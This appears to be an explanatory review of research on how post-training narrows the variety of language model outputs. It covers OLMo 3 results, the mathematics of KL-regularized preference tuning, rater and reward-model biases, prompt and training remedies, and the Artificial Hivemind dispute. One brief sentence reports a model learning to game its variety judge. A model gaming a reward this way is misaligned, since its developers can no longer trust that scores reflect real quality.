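The Think models reason through a problem before answering, and this reasoning might itself lead them to the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty block in place of the reasoning, which made the models answer immediately.

The paper concludes that variety did not recover on any task, but its figures show that it did on summaries of Reddit posts. Without reasoning, the mean distance between these summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The distance also rose on both sets of news summaries. However, the share of Reddit summaries that beat the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5%, so some of the recovered variety was probably just worse writing.

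Averaged over the other 12 tasks, the distance was about 0.12 both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, stories were slightly more varied (0.245 instead of 0.199) but still far less varied than the base model's (0.540). Accuracy on mathematics and code dropped sharply. For most tasks, then, the trained model itself is narrow whether or not it reasons first, so a user can't get the lost variety back by asking for a quick answer.

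### Discarded errors and real narrowing

Part of the loss occurs only because the models give fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated this share on six tasks that software can mark. They measured variety among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If training only removed wrong answers, variety among the correct answers would not change.

On the school mathematics problems, the mean distance among all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. By these averages, about 70% of the loss of variety came from correct solutions becoming more alike. Karouzos and colleagues put the share lower, at 57% to 64% across the mathematics tasks.

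The share varies widely on other tasks. It was 83% for instructions with checkable format requirements, but below 10% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so nearly all of the variety lost there had consisted of programs that did not work. On MBPP, another programming set, the paper gives 38%, but its table of averages implies about 65%. A separate comparison of how the working programs were built supports the higher figure, since the distance between MBPP solutions fell from 0.93 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. A weakness of all these estimates is that the method needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, so for a weak base model it relies on the problems that model finds easiest.

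Even when a problem has only one right answer, real narrowing makes it less useful to ask a model many times and take the most frequent answer, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 tries, this method raised the base model's score on the school problems from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's score only from 93.0% to 93.4%, because Think's 16 attempts were nearly identical. Both models found the right answer at least once for about 95% of the problems, so training mostly improved reliability here.

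Nobody can split the loss this way for stories or contested topics, because they have no answer key. Some of the base model's variety on those tasks must also have been junk, since the judge rarely preferred its stories. The 63% loss on stories therefore overstates the loss of good ideas by an unknown amount.

### How much of the blame belongs to preference tuning

Karouzos and colleagues tested one model family, OLMo 3, at one size, and sampled the tuned checkpoints at one temperature. The two main lines also share the Think checkpoint as an ancestor, which makes it less surprising that they ended with similar variety.

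Results from OLMo 2, the previous generation, suggest that a model's size affects which training stage reduces variety most. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measures roughly how many plausible next tokens a model has to choose from as it writes a story. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced this number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced it more, by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning. *I've Seen How This Goes* reports that variety in the smaller OLMo 2 model fell at every stage, including the final reinforcement learning.

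Parikh ran the one-word questions on models from several stages of training and found the largest change at supervised fine-tuning in all three families of checkpoints that allowed the comparison. In the OLMo 3.1 model with 32 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched the most popular one among the 105 chat models rose from 23% to 54% at that stage, and later stages changed it little. Part of the rise reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. When asked to pick a word, the base model never answered with the cliché "serendipity". Supervised fine-tuning introduced that answer, then preference tuning with DPO cut it to 7% of answers and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports a significant loss of variety from ordinary supervised fine-tuning without preference tuning.

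So preference tuning can't be the only cause of the lost variety, and for Olmo 3's stories and answers on contested topics it was not the main one. It still contributes. Kirk and colleagues isolated its effect on summaries, and in Olmo 3 it removed more than a third of the variety Instruct still had. The order of the stages also makes its effect look smaller, because the first stage has the most variety to remove.

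Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning are not fully separate, because human preferences can enter through the fine-tuning examples. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on outputs that raters had given the top score. Many of Instruct's examples came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. A model that learns to imitate such answers may also learn their narrowness. The loss of variety would then appear at supervised fine-tuning, even though preference tuning of another model caused it. It is unclear from the Olmo 3 results how much of the loss arose this way.

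An experiment by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, supports the idea that the data can matter more than the method. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions with one answer for each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. With every method, the trained side came to dominate, even on topics outside the training data and in answers the models wrote in their own words. With further training, the models increasingly chose that side even when the prompt told them to answer from the other. Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view.

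Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training data, so any method that worked would have narrowed the models' answers. The methods should differ more when the data are mixed. If 55% of the example answers support a proposal and 45% oppose it, fine-tuning on them should push a model towards roughly the same split, whereas preference tuning with the same slight majority among raters can make the model give the majority's answer nearly every time.

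## Why preference tuning favours the typical answer, and what counters it

Preference tuning can magnify a slight majority in this way because of the goal that developers set for it. They want the model to earn high rewards, a reward being a number that predicts how much raters will like an answer. They also want it to stay close to the model they started from, because a model that only chases rewards may drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective trades one aim against the other:

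$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward, and π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, which usually comes from supervised fine-tuning. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they move apart. β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

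### The mix of answers that training aims for

One can work out which mix of answers scores highest. Define a candidate mix π* as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranged, this gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

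The first term is fixed. The remaining sum is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. DPO has the same target.

For any two answers a and b, Z drops out of the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

In the model of choice that most reward training uses, a reward gap of 0.2 between two answers means that 55% of raters prefer one and 45% the other. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by e², or about 7.4. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the tuned model should give the majority's favourite 88% of the time. At β = 1 it would reproduce the raters' 55 to 45 split, and at β = 0.01 the odds would be hundreds of millions to one.

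Suppose the starting model compares time to a river in 50% of answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%. With β at 0.1, the target is:

| Rewards | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| River 0.2 higher | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Weaver 0.2 higher | 22% | 13% | 65% |

So the formula amplifies whatever the reward favours, whether or not it is typical. The typical answer remains the most likely if the reward favours it too, or if no other answer's reward is high enough to offset the typical answer's higher starting probability.

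### Collapse as the optimum

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this formula that developers often set a training goal that is best met by narrow output. If so, more data, more computing power or a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to that goal. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as a rival that was equally likely before tuning.

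*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof shows only that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. Collapse can still happen in practice, because an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ meets that condition and nobody will ever see it.

A heavier penalty doesn't simply restore variety either. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the better one was about seven times rarer in the starting model. By the formula, the target makes the two equally likely at a β of about 0.13, while a higher β makes the common answer more likely and a lower β the better one. This value differs for other pairs of answers, so no single β gives every good answer a reasonable chance. A high β also leaves more probability on bad answers.

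GX-Chen and colleagues also consider tasks where every correct answer earns the same reward, as in much mathematics training. The reward gap between two correct answers is then zero, so their relative odds stay as they were in the starting model, whatever the value of β. The paper counts this as collapse if one correct answer starts out much rarer than another. "Collapse" is a strong word for this, because the target keeps the starting model's mix of correct answers and only fails to make the rare ones more common.

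### Why training can overshoot its target

In practice, training with equal rewards can still narrow a model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. Any run that settled on 2 departed from the formula, which would have kept 1 ahead.

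*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) explains how this could happen. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers beat it by 0.2. But training strengthens an answer only when the model produces it, so A gets an average push of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while B gets only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The model then produces A even more often, which widens the gap further.

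*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reaches the same winner-take-all result for training with right-or-wrong rewards. It also points out that every mix of correct answers earns the full reward, so the reward itself does not favour one correct answer over another. Both analyses are idealised. The drift towards one answer slows as wrong answers disappear, because correct answers then score barely above the average, and a KL penalty would work against the drift.

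However, that penalty may not work as the formula assumes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training software estimates it. A popular algorithm called GRPO adds the estimate in a way that doesn't optimise the intended objective, and when another common estimator is added in the same way, its average effect is zero. The formula is therefore a better guide to what developers intend than to what training produces. For example, it does not predict Kirk and colleagues' finding that a larger penalty reduced variety.

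### Raters' taste for familiar text

The formula does not explain why rewards would favour the typical answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to *typicality bias*, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text to equally good unfamiliar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read.

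To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured each answer's typicality as its probability under a base model. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of this by 42% with one base model and 47% with another. The effect remained when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

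Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more predictable one may be clearer or better organised, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. Zhang and colleagues also checked five base models against four preference collections, and the models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. That check did not match the answers for quality at all, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one collection.

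If the bias is real, its effect on the target is easy to derive. Let the reward be an answer's true quality plus α times the log of its base probability, and take the base model as the starting model. Then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\left(r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln \pi_0(y)\right)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the target is the base model's shares raised to a power above one and rescaled to add up to 100%. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the power is 3. Cubing and rescaling changes the river, thief and weaver shares from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 78%, 17% and 5%. This is like cutting the temperature to a third of its value, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the model.

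The size of the effect in real training is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 using the average log probability per token, but the formula needs the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. At a β of 0.1, that gives a power of about 1.06, which would hardly narrow the answers. At a β of 0.001, it gives 6.7. Typicality bias is a plausible cause of narrowing, but the HelpSteer figures alone aren't enough to establish that it is a major one. The bias also doesn't directly explain why OLMo 3 lost variety before preference tuning began.

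### One reward for raters who disagree

A reward model usually gives each answer one score, even if raters want different things. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarising earlier work, notes that pooling these raters' preferences amounts to a *Borda count*. Under this voting rule, an answer earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

With two answers, the larger group's favourite wins and the formula magnifies its lead, but with three or more, the winner can be an answer that few people ranked first. In the city divided over a ban on cars, residents might rate three answers by how close each is to their own view. Supporters and opponents would both rank the compromise second, while the people in between would rank it first and split evenly on the other two.

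| Answer | Ranked first by | Points per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Ban cars | 45% | 100 |
| Compromise | 20% | 120 |
| Don't ban cars | 35% | 80 |

A reward model fitted to these choices would score the compromise about 0.27 above the ban and 0.54 above the ban's opposite. If the starting model gave all three answers equally often, tuning at a β of 0.1 would push it towards giving the compromise about 93% of the time. In this way, preference tuning can push a model's answers towards the middle even if neither the public nor the base model favours it. Real raters may reward a well-argued answer that they disagree with, which would weaken the effect.

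Reward models can also introduce preferences that people don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them, for example, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People judged 100 pairs for each trait, with three judgements per pair. The preferences of four reward models differed from the majority judgement on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon, because the models favoured these traits much more than people did. However, people mostly shared the models' strong preference for lists.

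Small imbalances in the training data may be enough to cause this. In that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A reward model, the software that stands in for raters, can learn to treat such a feature as a sign of quality and then apply that rule too widely. Some of the blandness of chat models may therefore come from the reward model, and raters with more adventurous taste would not fix that part.

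### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that users can apply through the prompt alone. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, together with the probability of each. A collapsed model that always gives its most likely reply will tell the same joke every time it is asked for one. If it is asked for five, its most likely reply is a list, and a list that repeats one joke five times is unlikely. Users can also ask only for answers with a probability below some threshold, and lowering the threshold made the answers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash more varied.

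Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that such a list can reproduce the base model's mix of answers. The proof establishes only that a list with probabilities could express any mix. Experiments are needed to show whether a model will write down the right mix.

They compared requests for a single answer, a plain list and a list with probabilities, using models from several companies. The software scores are average embedding distances, expressed as percentages. The human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

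| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, software | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, software | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, software | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produces nearly all of the gain, and adding probabilities helps little. For stories, people saw almost no benefit from a plain list and a modest benefit from a list with probabilities. In one comparison, the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

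With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge, plain lists and lists with probabilities both lowered quality, but less for larger models. Asking larger models to reason first, or to add more answers over several turns, raised quality slightly. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Quality drops if the list gets too long, and a user who wants only one joke has to wait and pay for five.

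The extra variety can make model-written training data more useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions, then trained a small Qwen model on them. The Qwen model's average accuracy was 27.2% without this training and 26.1% after training on questions requested one at a time. It was 30.5% when the questions were requested in plain lists, and 32.7% when they were requested in lists with probabilities.

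*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from the probabilities. It tested questions that have many right answers and measured how many of them a model found. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o found 78% of them with the original verbalized sampling prompt and 93% with a simple request for all the answers. But the simple request found only 76% when it was placed in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, so the probabilities don't seem to have caused most of the gap. Listing known answers is also a different task from writing fiction. Still, a user who wants more options could sensibly start by asking for a plain list and treat the probabilities as optional.

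### Models that can describe a mix but not draw from it

Asking for probabilities has a clearer advantage when the user wants a realistic mix. GPT-4o gave A every time when told to give it 70% of the time, but it can easily write "A 70%, B 30%". Jang and colleagues measured this gap on five tasks using the total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one mix into the other. When the model drew one answer per call, the average distance from the requested mix was 0.52. Six reworded instructions and a step-by-step sampling procedure brought it no lower than 0.43. The procedure failed because it needs a random number, and the model's random numbers are lopsided too. When the model instead described the mix in a single call, either as probabilities or as a list of examples, the distance was 0.03.

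On these tasks the prompt stated the mix, so the model could describe it well by doing little more than repeating it. The survey test is more informative because the model had to estimate the mix. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 questions from American opinion surveys with the real results. When the model answered as 100 different people, the average distance from the real results was 0.46. When they asked it once for the spread of public opinion, the average distance was 0.22. That is still a large error, so a description can misrepresent public opinion even when it is much more accurate than simulated answers.

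*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a similar gap with travel destinations. Repeated requests to name one destination produced almost no variety. A single request for a list of destinations with probabilities returned 34 or 35 destinations, with an effective number of about 16 to 19.

Tuning thus seems to leave much of a model's knowledge of the alternatives intact, even though the model rarely gives them in response to ordinary requests. A user who needs random draws can ask the model once for the probability of each answer, then use ordinary software to draw from them. This works well for short answers such as survey options or names, but nobody can list every possible essay, so a user who wants one is choosing from a handful of candidates.

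### Rewards that count variety

The remaining remedies require retraining, so people who use a commercial chatbot can't apply them, but outsiders with an open model and enough computing power can. The simplest is to correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the vaguer or more padded answer was marked as worse. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases. A developer can also fine-tune a model on answers from the people whose variety it should match.

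Another approach is to make variety part of the reward. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each prompt, then trains it to make the ones that score above the group's average more likely. DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), multiplies each answer's quality score by a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how much it differs from the others.

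Suppose three answers in a group use a river and one uses a weaver, and all four have a quality of 0.8. If training rewards quality alone, they tie and training changes nothing. DARLING multiplies quality by a variety score. If that score is 0.3 for each river answer and 1 for the weaver answer, the products are 0.24 and 0.8, and the weaver answer becomes more likely. If the fourth answer were instead gibberish with a quality of 0.1 and a variety score of 1, its product would be 0.1, below the river answers' 0.24. DARLING multiplies the scores because adding them would tie the gibberish with the river answers at 1.1.

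When a model is rewarded for variety, any faults in how variety is measured affect what it learns. Lee and colleagues found this when their model learned to score well with its judge. Rewarding variety can also lower quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* combines group-level variety rewards with extra training on creative writing, which is meant to keep the prose good. Readers in that paper gave one method's stories low ratings, which suggests why such a safeguard is needed.

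According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), DQO, an earlier method for encouraging variety, gives every answer in a group the same variety reward, so it can't single out the answer that added something new. The paper's own method attaches a special token to each request and trains the model to answer differently depending on the token. *PRISM* (2026) lists other methods that reward rare outcomes or count what the model has already tried. It also warns against relying only on more varied training examples, since later training can reduce that variety to one dominant pattern again.

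### Changing the objective

GX-Chen and colleagues leave variety measures out and change the target itself. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks one common good answer, z, as an anchor. Every answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big(\ln \pi_0(z) - \ln \pi_0(y)\big)$$

Rarer answers get a larger bonus. In the formula for the target, the bonus exactly cancels the starting model's preference, so all good answers end up equally likely. The bonus can be small. If the starting model gives the river answer 50% of the time and the weaver answer 20%, and β is 0.1, the weaver answer's bonus needs to be only 0.09 larger than the river answer's.

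When asked to output 1 or 2, many runs with this change came close to an even split. The gains were smaller on open-ended requests. After ordinary training, a small Qwen model averaged about 3.9 distinct answers per prompt. One version of the new method reached 4.1, which is within the margin of error, and the other reached 4.6. Scores from a separate reward model also rose, so quality did not visibly suffer. However, the average distance between embeddings stayed below the starting model's. The method also treats every answer above the threshold as equally good, so a threshold set too low would promote mediocre ones.

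Some researchers would replace the KL penalty instead. The usual version has a reputation for settling on one peak of a target that has several, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) propose alternatives that favour covering all the peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reputation comes from fitting simple curves, such as a single bell curve, which can't cover two peaks. A language model can, so they think the shape of the target matters more than the choice of penalty. But a real model can't match every target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the ideal mix is out of the model's reach, a small β pushes training towards a few valid answers. The disagreement is largely about how flexible language models are in practice, which mathematics alone can't settle.

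To keep common answers from reinforcing themselves, Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group, a method called *inverse probability scaling*. If eight of ten answers use a river and one uses a weaver, all with a reward of 1, the reward for each river answer becomes 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the reward for the weaver answer becomes 1/0.1 = 10. Training then settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward.

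They first tested this on a grid with several equally good destinations. Ordinary GRPO ended up at one of them, while the scaled version reached them all. On the two-dimensional grid, the scaled version's mix of destinations was about nine times closer to the intended one. They also report less collapse, with equal or better performance, on molecule design and on reasoning puzzles with many valid solutions. The method doesn't suit training algorithms that rely on a second network to predict rewards, such as PPO, which is often used for RLHF.

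When good answers are scarce, producing answers in proportion to their reward can yield mostly mediocre ones. If one good answer earns a reward of 1 and ten mediocre ones earn 0.3 each, the mediocre ones make up 75% of the output. The method also requires a way to tell when two outputs count as the same answer, which is easy for a square on a grid or a molecule but not for an essay.

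## Do different models give the same answers? The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Switching from a repetitive chat model to another company's helps only if the second model gives different answers. The best-known evidence that it may not comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, which Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues released in October 2025. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, named it one of its four best papers. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined three of the paper's central results and concluded that the published evidence does not establish the effect.

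### The original study

To study requests that people really make, Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. They used GPT-4o to select the 26,070 with many valid answers and called this collection Infinity-Chat. About 58% of the requests are for creative writing, such as a joke about electric vehicles, and others are questions such as "Is honey magical?"

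Some of these requests are less open than others. When three people judged each of 100 requests, a majority called 89 of them open-ended, but about 19% of the estimates put the number of reasonable answers below three. Even very different writers would often give the same answer to a request with so few reasonable answers.

In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They set the temperature to 1 and top-p, another common setting, to 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, roughly the last 10% of the probability. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the mean cosine similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the mean ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote identical slogans, and different models' copy for an iPhone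 product shared whole phrases.

Answers were only slightly more varied on requests that people considered more open-ended. Across 42 models, the mean similarity was 0.800 on requests that at least one judge thought had more than 20 good answers, and 0.837 on the rest.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues sent it to 25 models, 50 times each, and plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map. They described "just two primary clusters", a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

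"Artificial Hivemind" also includes 31,250 human ratings, 25 for each of 750 answers and 25 for each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better. Scores from reward models and from chat models used as judges correlated less with people's average ratings when people disagreed or rated the answers about equally. This could contribute to making models' answers less varied, because preference tuning can magnify a small, arbitrary difference in score between two equally good answers. But part of the drop in correlation is statistical. When average ratings are nearly equal, small random errors can change their order, so even a good reward model would correlate less with people's ratings of those answers.

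### One dominant image, not two

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, and collected 9,000 answers. Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 answers that 43 open models had given to the original request about time.

The map may have made the answers look simpler than they were, because flattening an embedding from many dimensions to two discards most of the differences between answers. A map of the new answers kept only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and a map of the shared answers kept 18% to 19%.

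Three clustering algorithms, which did not use the flattened map, found 42, 5 and 4 groups in the shared answers. These counts depend heavily on the settings and sample size. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the shared answers to the size of their own sample, two of the three algorithms found only one to three groups. Clustering alone therefore doesn't refute the original description.

The text of the answers is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded what each answer compared time to, labelling 15 answers by hand and using Claude Fable 5 for the rest. An answer can compare time to several things, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

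| Image | New answers (750) | Shared answers (2,150) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The river is by far the most common image in both sets. Another instance of the model checked 200 answers for a river without seeing the earlier labels, and its labels matched them in 198 cases.

If anything, this correction makes the models look more uniform. Among answers that offer a single image, the river's share rises to 85% in the new set and 92% in the shared one. The rarer images come largely from models that answer with lists. In the new set, 26 of the 37 images appear only in answers that offer more than one. In the shared set, one model's brainstorming lists account for more than a third of all the images counted.

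Answers about time are also unusually uniform. In samples of 100 answers per topic, drawn from all 15 models, the most common idea made up about 72% of answers about change, 68% about time and 63% about the internet. It made up no more than 42% for any of the other nine topics, and only 23% for nature. The average across all 12 topics was 39%. So the time example overstates how much models usually agree, although 39% is still a lot of agreement for a request with so many possible answers.

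### How much similarity to expect

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which had a median of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues consider that baseline too low and instead use answers to the same request that express different ideas, which score 0.70 to 0.72.

Some of the agreement remains under this stricter comparison. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 when tested with a sampling method meant to add variety. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% exceeded that threshold when a model sorted the answers by idea, and 32% did when an algorithm grouped them by their embeddings. The original pairs therefore exceeded it about two to three times as often.

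This excess could overstate or understate the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with different ideas, whereas people sometimes have the same idea. A random sample of human answers would therefore include some closely matching pairs, and the models' excess over it could be smaller. But all the pairs in the new reference point come from chat models. If chat models share a way of writing that makes even different ideas look similar, human answers would be further apart and the models' excess would be larger.

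Neither team compared the models with people. When announcing the award, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) suggested that ten people might write ten unique metaphors about time, but the paper did not test this. People might also often compare time to a river, since the comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small online pilot but discarded the results because they suspected that most had come from chatbots.

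Another of the paper's statistics has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request, took the 50 most similar, and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 could come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, the 50 would be like a random draw, and about 22 of the 25 models would appear, since each would have a 12.5% chance of being left out. Eight is between these two figures, but nobody has measured how many of 25 varied writers would appear in the same test.

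### Changing the prompt

The two teams also disagreed about what to do. Jiang and colleagues tested *min-p*, a sampling rule that discards tokens whose probability is too low relative to that of the most likely token, and found that most answers remained very similar. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Jiang also tried raising the temperature to make the answers as random as possible, without success. The original paper concluded that developers needed to change how they train models.

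Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method does not rule out others, and that the paper never showed that changing the training works. They also argue that min-p was a poor test. When they reanalyzed human ratings collected by min-p's own developers, they found that the method produced no more variety than ordinary sampling. Other researchers have since increased variety by changing how models are trained, so the original recommendation may be reasonable even though the paper had no evidence for it.

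To see whether prompts could help, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote five alternatives to the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic. One asked for a creative metaphor, another for a memorable one that avoided clichés, and a third for one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told it to predict what most language models would write and choose something else. They tested all five on 15 models and 12 topics, with 50 answers per combination.

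The table compares the plain request with the most effective alternatives. The first three rows give the effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions the embeddings spread over.

| Measure | Plain request | Most effective alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within one model's answers | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Spread between models' average answers | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Spread of all answers pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
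| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Most common idea, as a share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34–35% |
| Answers that could not be classified | 20% | 39–45% |

The spread of the embeddings rose sharply, and the most common idea became less dominant. The effective number of ideas rose by only about a fifth, and the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The test covered only 12 topics, and the labelling model couldn't assign many of the answers to an idea, so this is only weak evidence that prompts fail to produce new ideas. Still, the result means most of the measured gain could come from more varied wording. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

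The prompts also increased variety more within each model than between models. The spread between models rose by about a quarter on one measure and did not rise on another. If everyone asks for startling imagery, each user may see more variety while different models still produce similar startling images.

### What the authors changed

Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026, shortly after the reassessment appeared. They changed three pieces of wording that Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised: the phrase "just two primary clusters", the use of "baseline" for the unrelated pairs, and the statement that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". The timing suggests the criticism prompted the changes.

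The abstract still reports a "pronounced" hivemind effect. The limitations section still mentions a dichotomy between rivers and weavers, but adds that this picture may be too simple and that embeddings may miss some of the variation in creative writing.

Both sides agree on the basic measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.805 within their own models, in line with the original result, and they agree that metaphors about time concentrate heavily on one image. They dispute the claim that there are two clusters, the size of the effect relative to a fair reference point, and the need for retraining.

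Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the number of clusters matters for the remedy. If models had learned only two images, no prompt could bring out a third, but rarer images already appear in some answers, so a prompt could make them more common. However, the rarer images come largely from models that offer lists, which weakens the argument. The researchers did not check whether each model had its own alternatives. Better evidence comes from verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers at once. People rated those answers as more varied.

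### Similar content, different wording

Part of the dispute is about what makes two answers the same. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured 25 features of answers from 18 models to 279 Infinity-Chat requests. They scored each feature on a scale where 1 means answers from different models are as alike as answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no more alike than randomly chosen answers.

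| Feature | Similarity between models |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, by embeddings | 0.905 |
| Meaning, compared sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Words in the same order (ROUGE-L) | 0.505 |
| Short shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.242 |
| Opening phrases | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.101 |

Different models therefore tend to cover similar content in different words, and each has its own habits for starting and ending an answer.

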